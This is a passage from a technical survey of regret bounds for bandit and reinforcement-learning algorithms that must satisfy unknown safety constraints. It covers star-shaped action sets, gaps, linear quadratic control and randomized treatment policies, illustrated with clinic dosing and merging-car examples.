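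If the expected regret under $\theta$ is below $\rho^2/(12\varepsilon^2)$, the divergence is below $1/2$, and the probability of any event differs by at most $1/2$ between the two cases. Under $\theta'$, a safe learner must keep $u\ge\varepsilon/(1+2\varepsilon)$ in every round with probability at least $1-\delta$. Under $\theta$ it therefore does the same with probability at least $1/2-\delta$, and each round costs at least $\varepsilon/(2+4\varepsilon)$. Setting $\varepsilon=(\rho^2/T)^{1/3}$ balances the two possibilities and gives

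$$\mathbb E[R_T]\ \ge\ \frac{\rho^{2/3}}{12}\,T^{2/3}$$

for $\delta\le1/4$ and $T\ge64\rho^2$.

With noise of scale 0.6, the bound is about 590 units of benefit for a million patients and 59,000 for a billion. So for some matrices $B$, no algorithm can improve on Safe-LUCB's $T^{2/3}$ rate by more than logarithmic factors when the gap is zero.

If the clinic also measured toxicity, ROFUL would have regret of order $\sqrt T$ on the same rectangle with the same rewards. Every reading near the best dose pair would help locate the limit. The rectangle is convex and all its corners are right angles, so in this example the difference between the two rates comes entirely from the feedback.

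A learner on a known ball also has to give up reward to gain information, yet its regret is only of order $\sqrt T$. After $n$ units of information, its aim is off by about $1/\sqrt n$, which adds only about $1/n$ to its regret per round. A safety margin of the same size adds about $1/\sqrt n$ per round, so the amount of information that minimizes total regret rises from $n=\sqrt T$ to $n=T^{2/3}$.

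### What a safe substitute costs and what it reveals

*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024; a version appeared at ICML 2025) compares the regret caused by caution with the information gained from it. The theory covers arbitrary action sets and constraint functions. After each round, the learner sees the loss of every action but only a noisy constraint value for the action it played, so only the constraint requires exploration. An adversary may choose the losses, which lie between 0 and 1, and regret is measured against the best single action that is safe in every round. The full model also allows a context in each round, such as a patient's measurements.

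The unknown constraint function $f^*$ belongs to a known class, and an action $x$ is safe if $f^*(x)\le0$. A regression method predicts the constraint value of each played action, with a total squared error of at most $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{OR}}$. The learner keeps the set $F_t$ of all functions whose values at past actions are close enough to these predictions. From $F_t$ it computes the optimistic set $O_t$, the pessimistic set $P_t$ and the confidence width $w_t(x)$, which is the largest difference at $x$ between any two functions in $F_t$.

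An ordinary online learning method then produces a probability distribution $\tilde p_t$ over $O_t$, as if all those actions were safe. A mapping $M$ replaces $\tilde p_t$ with a distribution $p_t$ over $P_t$, and the learner draws its action from $p_t$. The corresponding step in ROFUL scales the proposal down.

Sridharan and Yoo measure the quality of this replacement by

$$V_\kappa(\tilde p_t)=\sup_y\Big\{\mathbb E_{x\sim p_t}[\ell(x,y)]-\mathbb E_{\tilde x\sim\tilde p_t}[\ell(\tilde x,y)]\Big\}-\kappa\,\mathbb E_{x\sim p_t}[w_t(x)] .$$

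Here $\ell(x,y)$ is the loss of action $x$ when the adversary picks outcome $y$. The difference in braces is the most that the safe substitute can add to the loss. The last term subtracts $\kappa$ for each unit of uncertainty about the actions the learner plays, because playing an uncertain action yields information. $V_\kappa$ is positive when the added loss exceeds the amount subtracted, and it depends on $P_t$ and $F_t$ as well as on the recommendation.

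Their Theorem 4.3 holds with probability at least $1-3\delta$:

$$R_T\ \le\ \inf_{\kappa>0}\Big\{\sum_{t=1}^TV_\kappa(\tilde p_t)+\kappa W_T\Big\}+\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{OL}}+\sqrt{2T\log(1/\delta)},$$

$$W_T=\inf_{\alpha}\Big\{\alpha T+\frac{20\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{OR}}\,\mathcal E(\alpha)}{\alpha}\Big\} .$$

The sum of $V_\kappa$ is the regret from caution that is not offset by the information gained. $W_T$ bounds the total confidence width of the played actions, and the elliptical potential lemma gives such a bound for linear models. The term $\kappa W_T$ is the regret incurred in gaining that information. $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{OL}}$ is the regret of the method that makes the recommendations, and the last term accounts for the randomness in drawing actions.

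The quantity $\mathcal E(\alpha)$ is the eluder dimension, which measures how often a class of functions can surprise a learner. An action depends on earlier ones at scale $\alpha$ if any two functions in the class whose squared differences at the earlier actions sum to at most $\alpha^2$ also differ by at most $\alpha$ at the new action. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which, at some scale above $\alpha$, no action depends on those before it. For linear functions it is of order $d\log(1/\alpha)$, and $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{OR}}$ is of order $d\log T$. Choosing $\alpha=d/\sqrt T$ then makes $W_T$ of order $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors.

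If some $\kappa$ keeps $V_\kappa$ at or below zero in every round, the first sum disappears. Sridharan and Yoo write $\kappa^*$ for the worst ratio of extra loss to the width of the played actions. For one linear limit $b$ and the scaling map, they show

$$\kappa^*\le\frac{D_\ell D_a}{b} ,$$

where $D_a$ is the length of the longest action and $D_\ell$ bounds how fast the loss changes with the action. The formula follows from ROFUL's bound of $w_t(x_t)/b$ on the fraction given up, since giving up a whole action adds at most $D_\ell D_a$ to the loss. In a one-drug clinic with doses up to 1, a limit of 0.5 and a benefit of 1 per unit, $\kappa^*$ is at most 2.

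For linear losses, the regret is then of order $(d/b)\sqrt T$, up to logarithms. The best previous bound in this setting was $T^{2/3}$, for an algorithm that explores first. With $m$ linear constraints and a measurement of each, the bound on $\kappa^*$ stays the same, but the regret bound grows by a factor of $m$.

If the learner only has to keep the total constraint violation low, it can play the recommendations directly. The regret is then at most $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{OL}}$, and the total violation is at most $W_T$. The learner needs the mapping, which brings in $V_\kappa$, only for per-round safety.

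### A better rate for some cusps

The measure is also useful when $\kappa^*$ is infinite. Take the vector model with the region $|y|\le x^2$, cut off at $x=1$, and let the zero response be the point $(0.5,0)$. The available doses form a star-shaped set about zero. Moving a response a fraction $s$ of the way towards $(0.5,0)$ leaves free space of order $s^2$ around it. The scaling argument therefore gives up a fraction of order $\sqrt w$, where $w$ is the width of the played action. Near $w=0$, the ratio of $\sqrt w$ to $w$ has no upper bound. But for every positive $\kappa$,

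$$\sqrt w-\kappa w\ \le\ \frac1{4\kappa} .$$

Up to constants, logarithms and dimension factors, the total regret is at most $T/\kappa+\kappa\sqrt T$. Setting $\kappa=T^{1/4}$ gives $T^{3/4}$, which improves on the $T^{4/5}$ from explore-then-exploit. The elliptical potential lemma bounds the total width, so the calculation also works with bandit feedback on the reward if the learner uses optimism as before. For the general cusp $|y|\le x^p$, given a zero response from which the same kind of scaling works, the rate is $T^{1-1/(2p)}$.

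Neither the sharpness paper nor Sridharan and Yoo make this calculation. The calculation leaves a gap because the lower bound for regions of any shape is only of order $\sqrt T$.

### Where the measure stops deciding

Sridharan and Yoo also prove a lower bound. They fix one loss function for all rounds, assume that every unsafe action has the same loss as the best safe one, and require a finite eluder dimension at every scale. If for some $\kappa>0$ the average

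$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^TV_\kappa(\tilde p_t)$$

has a positive limit whatever mapping the learner uses, then no learner with per-round safety can have sublinear regret. The proof finds a set of safe but inferior actions that the learner could not extend even if it knew their constraint values exactly.

This theorem separates linear from sublinear regret. Both $\sqrt T$ and $T^{2/3}$ are sublinear, so an average that tends to zero is compatible with either. In the linear model, a bounded $\kappa^*$ guarantees $\sqrt T$ regret, but an unbounded one doesn't rule it out, because a different mapping or algorithm might still achieve it.

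For example, suppose a drug is harmless up to an unknown threshold dose $\tau$. A dose $x$ has benefit $x$ and average toxicity $\max(0,x-\tau)$, which must not exceed zero. The clinic observes toxicity after every dose, but all safe doses have the same average reading, so they give no information about where the threshold lies. Now suppose the clinic can give a patient a blood test instead of the drug, and the test gives a noisy reading of $\tau$.

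After $n$ tests, the clinic has lost benefit of order $n$ and knows the threshold to within about $1/\sqrt n$. The best trade-off between testing losses and precision again gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$. No safe learner can improve on this rate, because distinguishing two thresholds $\varepsilon$ apart takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ tests, and until then the learner must keep to the lower one. If the mapping assigns tests to a fraction of about $T^{-1/3}$ of the rounds, the average of $V_\kappa$ tends to zero. With a linear toxicity curve, the average of $V_\kappa$ need not be positive either, yet regret of order $\sqrt T$ is possible.

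Observing the constraint is therefore enough only if the values observed at nearly optimal actions vary with the position of the boundary, as they do for a linear constraint.

### Safety corrections as exploration

Control problems raise the same issue in a system with memory. The linear quadratic regulator is a standard model in which a controller keeps a system near a target while using little effort. In one dimension, the position $s_t$ might be a room's deviation from the desired temperature and the control $u_t$ the amount of heating or cooling. The position changes according to

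$$s_{t+1}=k\,s_t+m\,u_t+\xi_t ,$$

where $k$ and $m$ are unknown numbers and $\xi_t$ is random noise. The cost of each step is a weighted sum of $s_t^2$ and $u_t^2$.

*Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2024) requires that, with high probability, the expected next position, $k s_t+m u_t$, stays between two known boundaries at every step. For bounded noise, this is equivalent to a strict limit on the position itself. Regret is the extra cost compared with the best controller from a chosen class when $k$ and $m$ are known.

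Without safety limits, the best controller is linear, with $u_t=-Ks_t$ for some constant $K$. The expected next position is then $(k-mK)s_t$, so a learner that always uses the same linear controller can estimate $k-mK$ but not $k$ and $m$ separately. To estimate both, it has to vary the control in some other way, which normally raises the cost.

Schiffer and Janson's basic algorithm starts with a controller known to be safe and adds a small random push up or down at each of the first $T^{2/3}$ steps. This reduces the error in the estimates of $k$ and $m$ to about $T^{-1/3}$. The learner then computes the best controller for its current estimates. Whenever that controller's choice could break a limit under some plausible $k$ and $m$, the learner uses the nearest control that is certainly safe. Under their assumptions, the regret per step is proportional to the estimation error, so total regret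 is of order $T^{2/3}$ for any noise with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's.

Schiffer and Janson obtain $\sqrt T$ regret when the noise often carries the system from one end of the safe range to the other. Normally distributed noise does this if the boundaries stay fixed as $T$ grows. The learner then has to correct its control near a boundary in a constant share of the steps. Each correction aims the expected position at the boundary, so the control is no longer proportional to $s_t$ and the learner can estimate $k$ and $m$ separately. After the initial phase, the estimation error falls like $1/\sqrt t$ without any added randomness. Schiffer and Janson call this "free exploration". The initial phase now takes only about $\sqrt T$ steps, which for a million steps means about 1,000 instead of about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

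The $T^{2/3}$ result is only an upper bound, so these results do not establish that the rate depends on the noise distribution. In a second paper under the same title, Schiffer and Janson (2025) prove a √T rate for every noise distribution of this kind when the comparison class consists of truncated linear controllers. Such a controller follows $u_t=-Ks_t$ unless that would break a limit, in which case it aims exactly at the boundary. Schiffer and Janson consider this class a stronger benchmark than the purely linear controllers in earlier work, which must be safe without truncation.

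After about $\sqrt T$ steps of exploration, the estimation error is of order $T^{-1/4}$, and the algorithm checks which of two cases applies. With large noise, the learner makes frequent corrections to stay within the limits, and these provide the missing information. With small noise, the limits rarely require corrections, so the learner uses the best controller for the problem without limits. The estimation error then adds regret of the order of its square at each step, or about $\sqrt T$ in total. The learner still needs a correction in a share of about $T^{-1/4}$ of the steps, and each correction adds about $T^{-1/4}$ to the regret, for another $\sqrt T$ in total.

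Both papers cover only one-dimensional systems. *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) proves √T regret in several dimensions, with normal noise and chance constraints, which must hold with a given probability at each step. Regret is measured against the best stable linear controller that meets the same constraints. Earlier work on such systems proved $T^{2/3}$ regret for bounded noise and constraints that must hold for every possible disturbance. Whether √T is possible under those stricter constraints remains open.

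Their algorithm describes a policy by the long-run covariance matrix of the positions and controls it would produce, which makes both the cost and the constraints linear. The learner picks an optimistic covariance matrix and mixes it with the estimated matrix for zero control, which they assume to be strictly safe, until the mixture is certain to satisfy the constraints. This is ROFUL's scaling step applied to policies. It works without high-regret experiments because the uncertainty about a policy's safety depends on the combinations of position and control that the policy produces, and running the policy gives the learner data about those combinations.

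## Regions with gaps, isolated actions and cut-outs

ROFUL moves an uncertain action towards a known safe point until the action is certainly safe. This works only if the actions along the way exist. Collision rules, fixed tablet sizes and lists of unrelated treatments leave gaps in the set of available actions. Regret can then grow linearly with the number of rounds, even if the safety limit is linear and the learner gets a noisy toxicity reading after every action.

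### Which shapes leave a way out

A set is star-shaped about one of its points if it contains the whole line segment from that point to every other point in the set. In a drawing, the whole set would be visible from that point with no gap in the way. A disk, like any other convex set, is star-shaped about all its points. A five-pointed star is star-shaped about the points of its central pentagon but not about the tip of an arm, because some segments from the tip to other arms leave the star. A ring is not star-shaped about any point, because the hole always lies between that point and part of the far side. A set made of two separate pieces isn't either, because every segment from one piece to the other crosses the gap between them.

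With a linear safety limit, if toxicity is within the limit at both ends of a segment, it is within the limit all along the segment. If an action set is star-shaped about a safe point, its safe part is therefore star-shaped about the same point, and the learner can approach any safe action from that point in a straight line through safe actions.

Star-shaped sets can also make each round easier to compute. Pacchiano and colleagues consider sets made of finitely many segments that start at the safe action. The optimistic reward is convex, so on the certified part of each segment it is highest at one of the ends. The learner uses a simple line search to find how far it can certify each segment, then compares the optimistic reward at the ends.

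### Unrelated treatments

Suppose a clinic chooses among three treatments whose effects are unrelated. The linear model can represent them by giving each treatment its own axis, so the actions are the unit vectors $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$, and the vector $a$ lists the three toxicities. The earlier formulas still hold, but the matrix $V_t$ is diagonal. Giving the first treatment to $n$ patients raises the first diagonal entry from $\lambda$ to $\lambda+n$ and leaves the other two at $\lambda$.

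The confidence width of the second treatment therefore remains $2\beta_t/\sqrt\lambda$ as long as the clinic avoids it. Its estimated toxicity remains zero, and its highest plausible toxicity is $\beta_t/\sqrt\lambda$, which is never below $S$, the largest value that the known bounds allow. Giving more patients the safe treatment does not change this, so per-round safety is impossible here, as Pacchiano and colleagues point out.

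If the clinic could give 90% of the first treatment together with 10% of the second, each reading would also give some information about the second. This is sometimes possible with drugs, but not with operations, which are either performed or not.

### When the known safe set cannot grow

Sridharan and Yoo prove a more general impossibility result, Proposition 4.6, for arbitrary actions and constraint functions. As before, an action $x$ is safe if $f^*(x)\le0$, and the learner knows only that $f^*$ belongs to some class of functions. They assume there is a set $P^*$ of actions with three properties.

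Every action in $P^*$ is truly safe, so the proof can assume the learner knows the whole set from the start, which only makes learning easier.

No amount of data from $P^*$ can certify an action $x$ outside $P^*$ as safe, because the class contains a function that equals $f^*$ on $P^*$ but makes $x$ unsafe.

Staying in $P^*$ is costly. The best action in $P^*$ has a loss at least $c^*$ higher than the best safe action overall.

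Under these premises, any safe learner has regret of at least $c^*T$. Suppose a learner leaves $P^*$, and let $x$ be the first action it picks outside. Its earlier readings would have had the same distribution under a function that makes $x$ unsafe, so it would have been just as likely to pick $x$ under that function and break the limit.

The proposition does not show how the bound depends on the permitted failure probability $\delta$, but this is easy to derive for finitely many actions. The learner leaves $P^*$ through any particular action with probability at most $\delta$. If $k$ actions lie outside $P^*$, the learner therefore stays inside for the whole run with probability at least $1-k\delta$, in which case its regret is at least $c^*T$.

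Separate treatments satisfy all three premises, with the current treatment as the only member of $P^*$. If the current treatment has a benefit of 0.5 and an untried safe treatment has a benefit of 0.8, a clinic with a million patients loses 300,000 units of benefit. Knowing all the benefits in advance would not help, because the clinic would still not know the untried treatment's toxicity.

Even a convex action set can satisfy the premises if the safe starting point has no slack. In an example by Sridharan and Yoo, an action $x$ is safe if $v\cdot x\le0$ for an unknown vector $v$. The learner knows only that $x=0$ is safe, and readings there are pure noise.

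### A gap that only slack can bridge

Linear regret is also possible when exact measurements of the known safe actions would be enough to show that the best action is safe. Suppose the one-drug clinic stocks tablets of 0.25 and 0.5 that it cannot split. The toxicity limit is 0.5, the benefit is 1 per unit of dose, and the clinic already knows that the small tablet is safe. If it knew the toxicity slope exactly, it could tell whether the large tablet is safe, so Proposition 4.6 does not apply.

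Suppose the true slope is exactly 1, so the large tablet just meets the limit. At any higher slope, the large tablet is unsafe, and a safe learner must avoid it throughout with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a fixed number of patients and normal noise, the readings under slopes $1+\varepsilon$ and 1 become indistinguishable as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. The learner must therefore also avoid the large tablet with probability at least $1-\delta$ when the slope is 1, and when it does, its regret is at least $0.25T$. If the clinic could give every dose between 0 and 0.5, ROFUL would have $\sqrt T$ regret.

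A positive safety gap limits the regret. With noise of scale 0.6, the standard error of the slope after $n$ small tablets is $0.6/(0.25\sqrt n)=2.4/\sqrt n$. The table assumes an accurate estimate of the slope and a margin of three standard errors.

| True slope | Toxicity of the large tablet | Patients before it is certified | Benefit lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 5,200 | 1,300 |
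| 0.99 | 0.495 | 520,000 | 130,000 |
| 1 | 0.5 | no finite number | 0.25 per patient |

The number of patients grows with the inverse square of the gap, as in the analysis of Safe-LUCB. When the gap is zero, a learner on a set without holes can use a slightly lower dose, but here the next lower dose is half as large.

Sridharan and Yoo give a condition under which isolated actions do not cause this problem. They consider finitely many actions and require any two candidate constraint functions to differ by at least a fixed $\Delta_0>0$ on some known safe action. The learner plays the safe action on which the remaining candidates differ most until only one candidate is left. The ratio $\kappa^*$ of extra loss to uncertainty is then at most $1/\Delta_0$. If the clinic knew that the slope was either 0.9 or 1.1, the small tablet's readings under the two slopes would differ by 0.05, and $\kappa^*$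 would be at most 20. If the slope can take any value in an interval, no positive $\Delta_0$ exists.

### Unsafe zones and narrowing passages

A continuous range of available actions does not help if the learner cannot certify any action beyond an unsafe zone as safe. For example, a motor may be safe at speeds from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3 but vibrate too strongly in between, with its most productive speed above 2. The operator knows only that vibration changes by at most $L$ per unit of speed.

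From a speed with slack $g$, the operator can certify speeds up to $g/L$ away. The slack falls to zero at speed 1, so certification stops there. A vibration curve that keeps rising beyond 1 would be consistent with every reading from the lower range, so this range satisfies the premises of Proposition 4.6. Regret is linear, even though the available speeds continue without a gap to the best one.

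A bandit learner can jump from any action to any other, so to cross a gap safely it only needs enough evidence that the action on the far side is safe. In the vector model, the learner knows the outline of $E$, including any holes. Once it has estimated the linear map well enough, it can certify a response with slack on the far side of a hole without trying anything in between. The motor's operator cannot do this, because a bound on the rate of change is too weak to certify distant speeds.

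A passage that narrows to a cusp is a milder obstacle, because the learner can certify points closer and closer to the tip. Regret can still be sublinear, as the earlier calculations for cusps showed.

### A short stretch before the limit

The clinic with two tablets can avoid linear regret if it has a few more dose sizes to choose from. Suppose a syrup that allows any dose from 0.45 to 0.5 replaces the large tablet, and the slope is again 1. The clinic can give a dose of 0.45 once it knows that the slope is at most $0.5/0.45\approx1.11$. Learning this takes about 4,200 small tablets and loses about 1,050 units of benefit. The clinic can then raise the dose towards 0.5 as its uncertainty falls, as it would on an unbroken range. The regret is a fixed amount plus a term of order $\sqrt T$, even though the doses between 0.25 and 0.45 are still missing.

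*Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a condition of this kind for sequences of decisions. In each of $K$ episodes, the learner takes $H$ actions, and each action affects the next state. A known function $\phi(s,a)$ describes action $a$ in state $s$ by $d$ numerical features. The expected reward, the expected cost and the probabilities of the next state are all linear in these features. The expected cost of every action must be at most $\tau$, and in every state $s$ the learner knows an action $a_s^0$ with zero cost.

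The set of features of all actions in a state takes the place of the action set, and it can have gaps even though the model is linear. For example, a car waiting to join a main road can creep forward and let another vehicle pass, or accelerate and merge ahead of it, but the speeds in between would cause a collision. The two options lie in separate parts of the set, and no straight line within the set connects them.

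Their Local Point Assumption replaces star-shapedness with two local requirements. In every state, the feature set must contain a ball of radius $\epsilon<\tau/\sqrt d$ around the known safe action. The ball lies in a plane of dimension $d-1$ because the probabilities in the model restrict all features to such a plane. The cost vector has length at most $\sqrt d$, so every action in the ball is safe. In the clinic example, the small tablet corresponds to the ball.

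The other requirement concerns actions close to the limit. If an action has a cost $c$ between $\tau-\iota$ and $\tau$, for some fixed $\iota<\tau$, the set must contain the points

$$\nu\,\phi(s,a)+(1-\nu)\,\phi(s,a_s^0)\qquad\text{for}\qquad \frac{\tau-\iota}{c}\le\nu\le1 .$$

This is the part of the segment towards the safe action along which the cost falls to $\tau-\iota$. The rest of the segment may be missing.

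A ring can meet this condition. Suppose it lies between radii 0.5 and 1 around the origin, the known safe action is $(-0.75,0)$, and cost rises with the first coordinate. If the limit allows a first coordinate of up to 0.6, the condition holds with $\iota=0.05$. It then applies to points with a first coordinate of at least 0.55, and these can move toward the safe action until they reach 0.55 without entering the hole. If the limit is 0.4 instead, the condition fails, because a point near the limit on the edge of the hole would move straight into it. The learner could still retreat around the ring, but the condition only covers movement directly toward the safe action.

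The assumption is not always weaker than star-shapedness. A set of thin rays from the safe action is star-shaped but contains no ball.

### The algorithm and its regret bound

The algorithm, NCS-LSVI, spends the first $K'$ episodes on random actions at distance $\epsilon$ from the safe action. It then uses least squares to build a pessimistic set in each state and picks the action in this set with the highest optimistic value. Its uncertainty bonus includes an extra term for the constraint, which makes up for the reward lost when the best action is not yet certified.

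The required length of the random phase is

$$K'\ \ge\ \max\Big\{\frac{8d}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{dH}{\delta},\ \ \frac{2d}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\frac{16\beta_2^2}{\iota^2}-\lambda\Big)\Big\} ,$$

where $\beta_2$ is the confidence radius for the cost. The second expression is exactly Lemma 2 of Amani and colleagues, with $\iota/2$ as the safety gap and $\epsilon^2/d$ as the information gained per round. After this phase, the pessimistic set contains every action with slack of at least $\iota/2$, on whichever island it lies. For actions with less slack, the learner can use the short stretch before the limit.

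With probability at least $1-3\delta$, the algorithm stays safe and its regret $R_K$ over $K$ episodes satisfies

$$R_K\le K'H+2H\sqrt{(K-K')H}\,\log\frac{d(K-K')H}{\delta}+2H\Big(\beta_1H+\frac{\beta_2H^2}{\tau}\Big)\sqrt{2(K-K')\,d\log\frac{d\lambda+2KL^2}{\lambda d}} .$$

Here $\lambda=1$, $L\le1$ bounds the length of the features, and the two confidence radii are

$$\beta_1=c_\beta\,dH\sqrt{\log\frac{dK}{\tau\delta}},\qquad \beta_2=\rho\sqrt{d\log\frac{2+2KH/\lambda}{\delta}}+\sqrt{\lambda d} ,$$

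where $\rho$ is the noise scale and $c_\beta$ is a constant that Roknilamouki and colleagues do not specify.

The random phase grows only like $\log K$, through $\beta_2^2$, whereas in explore-then-exploit it grows like $K^{2/3}$. For large $K$, the total regret is therefore of order $\sqrt K$, up to logarithms. For star-shaped feature sets, NCS-LSVI needs no random phase, and its regret is of order $(1+1/\tau)\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$, up to logarithms. The abstract gives the same main term for sets with gaps, but the theorem's bound is larger by a factor of $H$.

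### How gaps enter through the covering number

In sequential problems, gaps cause a difficulty that does not arise in bandits. Standard error bounds assume a regression target that is fixed in advance, but the learner estimates an action's value partly from its own estimate of the next state's value, which depends on the same data. The proof therefore bounds the error for every value function that the algorithm could produce.

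There are infinitely many such functions, so the proof approximates them with a finite list. Each function must differ from some function on the list by at most $\kappa$ in every state. The covering number is the length of the shortest such list, and its logarithm appears in the confidence radius $\beta_1$.

Without a safety limit, the value of a state is the highest estimated value over a fixed set of actions, so a small change in the estimates changes the state's value only slightly. With an unknown limit, the learner maximizes over a pessimistic set that depends on the data, and a small change in the cost estimate can remove a whole isolated group of actions from this set.

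Roknilamouki and colleagues show this with a one-dimensional example. States are numbered from 1 to $N$, actions come from $[0,1/3]$ and $[2/3,1]$, and the value of an action $a$ is $a$. In state $s$, an action is safe if $\gamma sa\le2/3$. If $\gamma=1/100$, the best safe action in state 100 is $2/3$. If $\gamma=1/99$, safety in that state requires $a\le0.66$. This limit falls in the gap between the intervals, so the best safe action is $1/3$. Increasing $\gamma$ by about 0.0001 therefore halves the best safe value. Without the gap, that value would fall by less than 0.01.

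The same jump occurs between any two of the values $1,1/2,\dots,1/N$ for $\gamma$, so their value functions differ by at least $1/3$ in some state. For $\kappa<1/6$, no two of these functions can share an entry on the list, so the covering number is at least $N$. With infinitely many states, no finite list exists.

Such jumps cannot happen on a star-shaped set. If two sets of estimates give constraint values that differ by at most $\Delta$, an action allowed under one is also allowed under the other after scaling it towards the safe action by a factor of $\tau/(\tau+\Delta)$. The best value therefore changes by at most a constant times $\Delta/\tau$. Smaller values of $\tau$ require a longer list, which adds a factor of $\sqrt{\log(1/\tau)}$ to the regret bound. Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang missed this factor in a 2021 proof for star-shaped sets because they used a covering argument valid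 only for a fixed action set.

When the region has gaps, the scaled action may not exist, but the random phase solves this. After that phase, if $\Delta\le\iota/2$, both sets of estimates allow every action with slack of at least $\iota$. Actions with less slack can be scaled back along their short segments. The covering number then has the same bound as for star-shaped sets.

The example with two islands shows that this method of proof fails without a random phase. It doesn't show that the algorithm would have high regret, because the covering number is used to analyze the algorithm and doesn't itself add to the learner's regret.

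### A merging car

Roknilamouki and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulation of the merging car, with three steps per episode and six features. A ready-made collision module blocked a band of intermediate speeds at the first step, so the algorithm only had to learn to stay in its lane. Accelerating to merge was the best choice. They report sublinear regret with 2,000 episodes of random exploration, and the car never left its lane with any of the exploration lengths they tried. Without the collision module, the set of actions was star-shaped, and the algorithm had sublinear regret with no random exploration.

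The simulation is weak evidence for the theorem. The stated total of 1,000 episodes is inconsistent with a random phase of 2,000. With $d=6$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and an upper lane limit of $1/3$, the theorem would require more than a million random episodes, even for the largest possible $\iota$ and without noise. The program also restricted the actions to a grid, which contains neither a ball nor a segment, so the run only approximates the condition it was meant to illustrate.

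### Filling the gaps by randomizing

If the limit applies to the average over randomly chosen actions, the learner can fill gaps between actions by randomizing over them. Suppose the current treatment causes an adverse event in 10% of patients, the limit is 20%, and nothing is known about a new treatment. The clinic can still give the new treatment with probability $1/9$ and the current one otherwise. Even if the new treatment always caused an adverse event, a patient's risk before the treatment is chosen would be $8/9\times0.1+1/9=0.2$.

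The clinic now chooses a probability for each treatment, and the possible choices form a convex set, a triangle when there are three treatments. Every draw of the new treatment also gives a reading of its toxicity. For $k$ unrelated treatments, Pacchiano and colleagues prove regret of order

$$\frac{1-r_0}{\tau-c_0}\sqrt{kT} ,$$

up to logarithms, where $r_0$ and $c_0$ are the average reward and cost of the known safe treatment, and rewards are at most 1. Their algorithm finds the probabilities by solving a linear program in each round.

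*Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan, 2026) allows rewards and costs to depend on a patient's characteristics in nonlinear ways. The cost limit applies separately to each type of patient, so low risk for one patient cannot make up for high risk for another. The algorithm has no separate exploration phase. It fits the cost function to all past data and keeps every candidate cost function close enough to that fit. It then considers only treatment probabilities that satisfy the limit under all remaining candidates. Among these, it favours high estimated reward, treatments it has rarely chosen for similar patients, and uncertain costs.

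For finitely many treatments and fixed slack $\tau-c_0$, Hu and colleagues prove regret of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors. Their proof uses ROFUL's scaling step, but scales the probability of following the best policy instead of the dose. It mixes the best policy with the safe treatment until the mixture is certain to be safe. The reward lost by mixing is at most the uncertainty about the mixture's cost divided by the slack.

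Their result allows the treatments to have any geometry but restricts the class of possible cost functions. The class must contain the average of any two of its members, and a moderately long list of functions must approximate it. Hu and colleagues give a counterexample showing that approximation by a short list is not enough on its own. Unrelated treatments satisfy both conditions because their toxicities can take any combination of values between 0 and 1.

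Randomizing gives patients weaker protection than per-round safety. Suppose the new treatment causes adverse events in half of patients. Per-round safety would rule it out for everyone, but a clinic that randomizes may still give it with probability $1/4$, because a patient's risk before the draw is then exactly 20%. If the treatment is beneficial enough, the best policy under the weaker rule keeps giving it with that probability forever.
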